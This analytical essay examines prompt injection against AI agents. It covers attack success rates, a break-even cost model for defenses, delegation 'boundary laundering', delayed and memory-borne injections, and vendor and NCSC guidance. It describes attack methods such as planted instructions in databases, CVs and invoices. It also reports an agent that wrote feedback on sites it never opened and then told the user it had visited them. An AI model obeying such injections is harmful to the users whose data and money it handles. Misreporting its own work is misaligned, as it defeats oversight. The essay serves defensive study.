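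The formula may not carry over to injection. A jailbreak is usually a request for something harmful in itself, which a more capable model may be better at recognizing, but an injection can be a request for an ordinary payment that is harmful only because the user didn't want it.

The evidence on injection doesn't show a clear effect of the attacker's general capability. When Ma and colleagues changed the model that wrote AutoDojo's injections, the attack success rate against PIGuard was 28.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 24.9% with the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The small Qwen2.5-7B model that Guo, Liu and colleagues trained as an attacker succeeded in a third of its test cases against the far more capable GPT-5.4. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture this kind of specialized training. A developer therefore can't assume that a model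 is safe from attackers whose models are weaker. Attackers can also use more computation, which helped them more than it helped defenders in experiments by Howe and colleagues.

### What seven compromises a year would cost

Even if the measured rate is accurate, the third premise depends on what the agent does. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 documents a day, one in 1,000 contains an injection, and 0.2% of injections succeed, as with single attempts against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The expected number of compromises a year is:

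**10,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 × 365 = 7.3**

Suppose that each document is a separate task, worth 50 cents if the agent completes it. An architecture that lowered utility by 20 percentage points would leave 2,000 more tasks unfinished each day, a loss of $365,000 a year. Even if it prevented all 7.3 compromises a year, it would be worth using only if the average compromise did more than $50,000 of harm. The table repeats this calculation for other reductions in utility and for an ASR ten times as high.

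| Utility cost | Value of lost work per year | Break-even harm, 0.2% ASR | Break-even harm, 2% ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $18,250 | $2,500 | $250 |
| 5 points | $91,250 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 20 points | $365,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 40 points | $730,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The same model with the same attack success rate may need an architecture in one job but not in another, because the possible harm differs. A successful attack on an agent that only sorts newsletters might do a few dollars of harm, too little to justify the utility lost with any of these architectures. An agent that pays large invoices could lose more than $100,000 in one transfer, which could justify losing even 40 points of utility.

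The calculation makes the architecture look better than it is by leaving out the cost of building and running it. But it also assigns no value to blocked tasks, even though a person could often approve the action or finish the work.

The share of hostile documents matters as much as the attack success rate (ASR). If only one document in 100,000 contained an injection, the agent would be compromised about once every 14 years. An architecture that lowers utility by 20 points would have to prevent $5 million of harm per compromise to be worth using. However, attackers are likely to send more injections if the attacks are profitable.

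An average of 7.3 is also a poor guide to how bad a single year could be. An attacker who finds a working injection can put it in many documents, so an organization might have several quiet years and then dozens of compromises in a week. The damage from each compromise can also vary. David C advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. An organization that could not survive the worst case shouldn't base its decision on the average.

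A developer can also restrict only the most dangerous actions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check in ChatGPT that runs when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Tasks that send nothing out should be unaffected, so this check probably reduces utility much less than planning every action in advance. It also stops fewer attacks, because an attacker may want something other than information.

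### A low rate and a guarantee

An ASR describes how an agent responded to the attacks in a test. A guarantee covers every text an attacker could write, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If x is the untrusted text, the difference is:

**Low rate: when x comes from the tested attacks, a forbidden action is unlikely**

**Guarantee: for every possible x, no forbidden action occurs**

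A model with a measured attack success rate of zero may still be vulnerable. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 2.3%. Even that limit assumes the scenarios are a random sample of those attackers will use, but real attackers look for cases that testers missed. Nasr and colleagues likewise note that although testing can show that a defense is broken, it cannot prove that the defense is robust.

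A system with a guarantee can also have a higher measured ASR than one without. CaMeL's ASR reached 1.8% with GPT-5.4-mini in the AutoDojo tests, while GPT-5.5 with no architecture had an ASR of 0.0% on MultiAgentDojo. The benchmarks differ, so these figures don't rank the two systems. CaMeL's software enforces its policies however the attacker words the text, so the attacks that succeeded must have done something the policies allowed, done something the guarantee didn't cover, or exploited a flaw in the software.

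Ma and colleagues say that CaMeL and ROPE are immune to reworded injections only when their policies are correct. In the earlier bill example, a policy that accepts the account number from the bill would allow a fraudulent payment just as reliably as a legitimate one.

Rules about actions also don't stop false content that changes only the agent's answer. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to check whether a candidate's CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it. If the system's only output is a score, there is no forbidden action to block. Keeping the CV away from a planning model doesn't help either, because some model has to read it to produce the score.

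If a CV contains a hidden command, a resistant model would help by ignoring it, so resistance is still useful even with an architecture around the model. But if the candidate invents ten years of experience, the model could ignore every injected instruction and still give the wrong score. Neither an instruction hierarchy nor a limit on tools can establish whether a CV is true. OpenAI compares detecting the more sophisticated injections to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

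### What developers and security agencies advise

Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) all recommend protection beyond the model's own training, but they emphasize different kinds.

Anthropic relies heavily on trained safeguards. In November 2025, it said that even a 1% attack success rate was a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. By the time it made Claude in Chrome generally available in 2026, Anthropic was confident enough in its defenses to let the agent act without the user approving every step. A classifier now checks the actions instead. Business administrators can also restrict the agent to approved websites, a fixed rule that doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

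OpenAI puts more emphasis on limiting the damage. In December 2025, it said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It also called deterministic security guarantees "challenging", according to The Decoder. In March 2026, OpenAI said that its safety training stopped most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT, but advised developers to design systems assuming that some would succeed. It recommends placing the same kinds of controls on an agent as on a human employee in a similar job, such as a cap on refunds. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but says that using one won't always be feasible or cost-effective.

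Several of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's CaMeL also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Their research supports putting protection outside the model, but it isn't company policy. Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose issue brief on agents points organizations to established controls that don't depend on the model's judgment, such as isolating the agent from other systems and giving it only the access it needs. The brief doesn't commit either company to a particular architecture.

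The NCSC goes furthest in treating the model as untrustworthy. The NCSC's David C endorses a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger shouldn't control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency repeated in August 2026 that organizations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

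DIGIT reports that the NCSC advises additional safeguards where the consequences of a failure would be more than an organization is prepared to accept. These could include classifiers and deterministic checks. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not be suitable for a language model.

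## What changes as agents become more autonomous

A developer can make an agent more autonomous without changing its model. Autonomy here means how much of a task the user leaves to the agent, how long it works unsupervised, and what it may read and change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions and the user no longer approves each one. Auto mode became the default in mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. After this change, a successful injection could do more before a person noticed, even though the models were no more capable and no easier to inject.

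This raises the possibility that autonomy will outrun resistance. Models might get harder to inject while users hand over so much more work that the total harm still grows. The argument has five premises:

1. Vaguer requests make injections more likely to succeed.
2. The architectures that could compensate work badly on open-ended tasks.
3. Agents that delegate to one another can pass on injected text as if it were trusted.
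4. Longer runs and stored memory let an injection wait for a better moment.
5. A resourceful agent can cause harm without obeying any injected instruction.

The expected harm is a product of three quantities:

**expected harm = N × p × D**

The expected harm from prompt injection is N × p × D, where N is the number of injections the agent reads, p is the chance that each succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success. Better training lowers p, but greater autonomy can raise all three. If a new model halves p, but its users expose it to five times as many injections and give it access to accounts where a success does twice as much damage, the expected harm is five times higher (0.5 × 5 × 2). Most of the experiments on the five premises measure p and not how fast N and D are growing in real use, so the conclusion is an extrapolation even where a premise has good data.

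### Requests that leave more to the agent

Ma and colleagues sorted the AutoDojo tasks by how much the user's request leaves to outside content. Some requests are complete, such as a request to change the user's address that includes the new one. Others specify the action but leave details to the content, as in the bill example. A few leave the action itself to the content, such as a request to do everything on a web page's to-do list. The table shows the static attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo with no added defense.

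| Model | Content chooses the action (24 cases) | Content supplies details (238 cases) | Request is complete (127 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 45.8% | 25.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Four of the five models have the same order. A likely reason is that an injection added to a to-do list doesn't conflict with the user's request, so an instruction hierarchy gives the model no reason to ignore it.

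The first column is weak evidence because its 24 cases come from only four tasks. Three of those tasks are in the Slack setting, where GPT-4o-mini was easiest to attack overall. Slack has no complete requests to compare these tasks with, so part of the gap may come from the setting. Only the Banking setting has all three kinds of request. There, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7%, 23.2% and 13.9% of the time, in the same order as the columns, but the first figure comes from a single task.

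AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks require agents to revise their plans, has 12 tasks in which the content an agent reads determines which action it should take. For GPT-4o-mini, the static attack success rate was 23.6% when the user's request was complete, 58.0% when content supplied missing details, and 73.7% when content determined the action. For Gemini, the rates were 20.6%, 68.3% and 57.0%. Leaving out details more than doubled the rate for both models, while leaving the action open as well raised it further for GPT-4o-mini and lowered it for Gemini.

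One of AgentDyn's three settings, which covers everyday errands, does not show this pattern. With no defense, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded there more than 66% of the time for every kind of request. Ma and colleagues found in the logs that agents in this setting made similar tool calls whatever the request, and so encountered injections about equally often. They suspect this is why the pattern is missing. If so, vague requests in the other settings may raise attack success partly by making the agent read more. The errands setting also supplies over half of the AgentDyn cases in which content chooses the action but under a fifth of those with complete requests, so it inflates the benchmark's overall gap between the two.

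Using a more resistant model helped least when the request was vaguest. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini had an attack success rate about 27 times lower on complete requests, but only 3.5 times lower when the request left the choice of action to content the agent read. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attack, so there were almost no successes for vagueness to multiply. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it seven times, all on tasks where content supplied details and none on the vaguest tasks. These results are therefore good evidence that vaguer requests make injection easier for models that are already fairly easy to inject, but little evidence either way for the most resistant models.

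Filters don't remove the effect. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time when the content determined the action and 17.3% when the request was complete. An injection doesn't need to contain a command if the user has already told the agent to act on the data, as with the altered bill that PIGuard let through. Asking the user to clarify a vague request isn't a simple remedy either. *ASPI*, a study that Ma and colleagues cite, found that agents became much easier to inject while they were trying to resolve an ambiguity.

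The architectural defenses Progent, DRIFT and ROPE did much better, keeping the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Haiku. The exception among the other models was DeepSeek with Progent, where adaptive attacks succeeded in five of the 24 vaguest cases. A developer who expects vague requests therefore has a reason to use an architectural defense, provided the agent can still do its work.

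### Architectures on open-ended work

The answer depends heavily on what the architecture restricts. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, which has 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attack cases.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Retained utility | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 (46.7%) | | 59.1% |
| DataFilter | 25 (41.7%) | 89% | 36.6% |
| PIGuard | 15 (25.0%) | 54% | 14.8% |
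| ProtectAI | 1 (1.7%) | 4% | 19.1% |
| Progent | 4 (6.7%) | 14% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 11 (18.3%) | 39% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 26 (43.3%) | 93% | 2.9% |

Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent's actions, which works badly when the agent discovers the necessary steps along the way. ROPE checks only the source of sensitive details, so the agent can still add a step nobody predicted.

Progent also gave less protection in the errands setting than on AgentDojo. Static attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 31.0% of the time, even though Progent blocked most of what the user wanted.

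The premise is too broad, since GPT-4o-mini completed only two fewer tasks with ROPE. But Gemini 2.5 Flash lost seven of its 22, and several of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing. ROPE also blocks legitimate actions whose details appear only in untrusted text, and users who delegate more will probably leave more details to such text. Nobody has measured how often ROPE blocks such actions in real work.

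### Agents that delegate to other agents

Developers increasingly build systems in which one agent coordinates others, each with its own tools. Protecting every agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that all used CaMeL, the design in which a planning model writes a program before any model reads outside text. They used GPT-5.2 for every role. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all the job applicants on Slack, and the researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside address.

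1. The database agent retrieves the records, including the injection, and returns them. Its planning model never reads them.
2. The coordinating agent's program has a quarantined model summarize the records, then pastes the result into a message that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie. The coordinating agent's planning model hasn't read the records either.
3. The notification agent treats the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model reads the injected instruction along with the genuine one and writes a program that does both.

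CaMeL worked inside each agent but failed between them, where text that one agent had marked as untrusted became part of another agent's trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any system of this type with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted text, assuming users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool. The proof shows that some request will allow the attack, but it doesn't show that such requests are common.

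Across five models on MultiAgentDojo, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. With CaMeL, about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded, all against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all involved boundary laundering. The benchmark takes its attack goals from AgentDojo, which has only single agents, so an attacker who deliberately targeted the boundary between agents might do considerably better.

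The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, is the stricter version of CaMeL whose costs on MultiAgentDojo were described earlier. It gives agents two separate channels for talking to each other. A simplified call to the notification agent could look like this:

```
notification_agent(
    message = "Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables = {"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planning model reads only the message. Its program can fetch the summary by name and pass it to the Slack tool, but the planning model never sees the summary's contents. The interpreter enforces this by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output. It also passes each value's record of origin between agents, so a policy can still check the value several agents later. With multi-CaMeL, none of the 4,745 attacks succeeded.

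On AssetOpsBench, an industrial maintenance benchmark, multi-CaMeL lowered clean utility by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than CaMeL alone. But measured utility can hide a loss of quality. In one run that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a completed task, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The planning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the feedback into its program before the agent had opened either site, and praised the clean design of a page that contained two genuine sentences and an injection. The agent sent this feedback to the site's owner and told the user it had visited both sites.

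The guarantee covers systems shaped like a tree, in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent and returns its results there. It doesn't yet cover agents that share a memory, leave messages in a queue or talk as equals. In those systems there may be no single call at which software can separate instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest as a general principle that information should never become more trusted merely by passing from one agent to another, but they leave enforcing this outside a tree to future work. The premise is therefore supported by a demonstration and a proof for systems of coordinated agents, but applying it to looser groups is still a reasonable extrapolation.

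### Attacks that wait

An injection doesn't have to take effect when the agent first reads it. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested injections that tell the agent to wait for a later event in the conversation. They built 896 pairs of injections, and the two in each pair had the same harmful goal and appeared in the same document. One version told the agent to act immediately, and the other told it to act only if the user's next message met a condition. Both versions had the same two turns to succeed, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent called the harmful tool.

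| Model | Immediate version | Delayed version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning off) | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 2.4% | 16.5% |

The immediate version never succeeded on the second turn, so the difference isn't due to the delayed version having an extra chance. For most models, nearly all of the delayed version's successes came on the second turn, as the attacker intended. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which often acted on the delayed version as soon as it read it.

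Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that delaying an injection is most useful against capable, well-defended models, which refuse the immediate version. Grok 4.20 and Llama 3.1 70B fit that description, but the two Qwen models refused nearly all injections, immediate or delayed. The immediate version was also a weak attack. It never succeeded against GPT-4.1, while the standard attacks on MultiAgentDojo succeeded 36.1% of the time. AutoDojo's static attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 50.4% of the time, compared with 19.4% for delayed injections. The experiment shows that delay can make a plain command much more effective, but it doesn't show that delayed attacks are more dangerous than the best immediate ones.

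It also shows that resistance to immediate attacks may not carry over to delayed ones. Meta-SecAlign's 70B model, which Chen and colleagues trained to ignore instructions in outside content, blocked every immediate injection in this study but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones, always on the later turn. Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that by then the injected text has become part of the conversation's history, and that training on single turns doesn't prepare a model for this. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every static attack in AutoDojo, but when it ran inside Claude Code, delayed injections succeeded in half of 30 trials and the immediate versions in none.

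That test was one of nine on commercial products. Delayed injections succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, and immediate ones in at most 3%. With 30 trials per product, a measured 43% could reflect a true rate from 27% to 61%. Most of the products also ran small or fast models, so the results are weak evidence of how a developer's strongest model would do.

Some of this weakness may be easy to fix, because existing defenses had never been trained on delayed attacks. On an undefended Llama 3.3 70B, 34.3% of the delayed attacks succeeded. A small detector that Szczepaniak and colleagues trained on such attacks lowered the success rate to 3.0%, at a setting expected to flag 5% of harmless documents by mistake. Retraining existing text classifiers lowered it to about 8%. The researchers acknowledge that their detector isn't hardened against an attacker who adapts to it.

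When an agent has memory, more time can pass between an attack and the harm it causes. In an example from Girrens and Wang, who developed SPA, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker wrote the invoice, a hidden instruction can reach the planning model on Tuesday when the agent looks up the saved details, or the agent can follow a sound plan but send the payment to the attacker's account.

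SPA stores each result as three separate parts: the value, a label recording how far it is trusted and who may read it, and a description of what it is. When a new request arrives, the planning model receives only the descriptions, which an earlier planning step wrote before any tool had run. The plan can refer to a stored value, but only the software that carries out the plan retrieves it. That software retrieves the label with the value, so an untrusted account number is still marked untrusted a day later.

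Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, with GPT-5.4 nano as the model.

| What the planning model sees | Label checks | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding stored text from the planner lowered clean utility by only 3.4 points, so a developer can close off the hidden-instruction route with little loss of utility, at least for this model. The label checks, which guard against the false account number, lowered it by another 27.2 points. The low attack success rates are weak evidence of security, because Girrens and Wang say that their fixed attack hardly tests delayed injection. Even when the planner could read the stored values, most of the injected instructions never reached a later plan.

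There is therefore good evidence that an injection can take effect later in the same conversation, but the danger from memory that lasts for days is mostly inferred from how such systems work. There is less evidence that length alone adds risk. Nguyen and colleagues found that longer runs by the same model were no easier to attack, and in tests by Guo, Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed injections less often on longer coding tasks. However, an agent reads more documents in a long run, which raises N in the formula even if p stays the same.

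### Harm without obedience

Instruction hierarchies and filters mainly target text that tells the agent what to do, but an attacker may not need such text. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, whereas a test commissioned by Anthropic recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The user in Rehberger's demonstration asked only for a summary of a web page, and according to The Next Web, the agent's own attempts to read the page led it to run the code.

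The commissioned test was much larger than Rehberger's. According to Anthropic's description, which Willison quotes, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each of Rehberger's rates comes from only five runs. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, but even 15% is far from zero. Both results can be accurate, because a success rate over 72 scenarios doesn't measure how often an attack unlike any of them would succeed.

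Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed. According to Crosley, the company regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and operating-system isolation and limits on network connections as the real security boundary. Those limits have an advantage against this kind of attack because they apply to whatever the agent does, whether or not anyone told it to.

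One researcher's result on one product shows that this can happen. The claim that such harm will become more common as agents get more resourceful is an extrapolation. OpenAI's test of a related behavior, working around genuine restrictions, doesn't show a steady increase, since GPT-6 Sol did this less often than its predecessor.

### Whether stronger models would close the gap

Stronger models might notice that something is wrong even when no instruction gives the attack away. Willison (2026) relays that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the compromise after the malicious program had started running and tried to stop it, but auto mode, a safeguard around the agent, refused the command. These runs are too few to show how often models notice in time, but they suggest that a developer who relies on the model to notice attacks has to let it act on what it notices, which means giving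 it even more autonomy.

Better models may also learn to work within an architecture's limits. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL scored an average of 0.85 points lower than CaMeL with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, compared with 3.2 points lower across all five models. The margins of error overlap, so this only hints at a trend. But better planning doesn't help when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, because the plan has to come from the list itself. If the user declares the list trusted, anyone who can edit it can direct the agent, whether the model is weak or strong.

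The most promising reply is that stronger models could write better rules for other agents. AutoDojo doesn't test this, because GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote all the rules for Progent and DRIFT. Some of Progent's collapse on AgentDyn may therefore reflect a weak rule writer rather than a flaw in the design. The most direct evidence is the earlier ROPE experiment, in which a GPT-4o-mini agent completed far more AgentDyn tasks when Claude Opus 4.8 set the rules than when cheaper models did. But overly permissive rules can also let an agent complete more tasks, so a fair comparison would need to count successful attacks as well.

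How much a more capable rule writer helps also depends on what text it receives. ROPE's rule writer receives no untrusted text, so an injection cannot reach it. DRIFT uses a language model to judge actions during the run, and Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on all three models they focused on. Replacing that judge with a more capable model might lower these rates, but the judge would then need to be as resistant to injection as the agent it protects.
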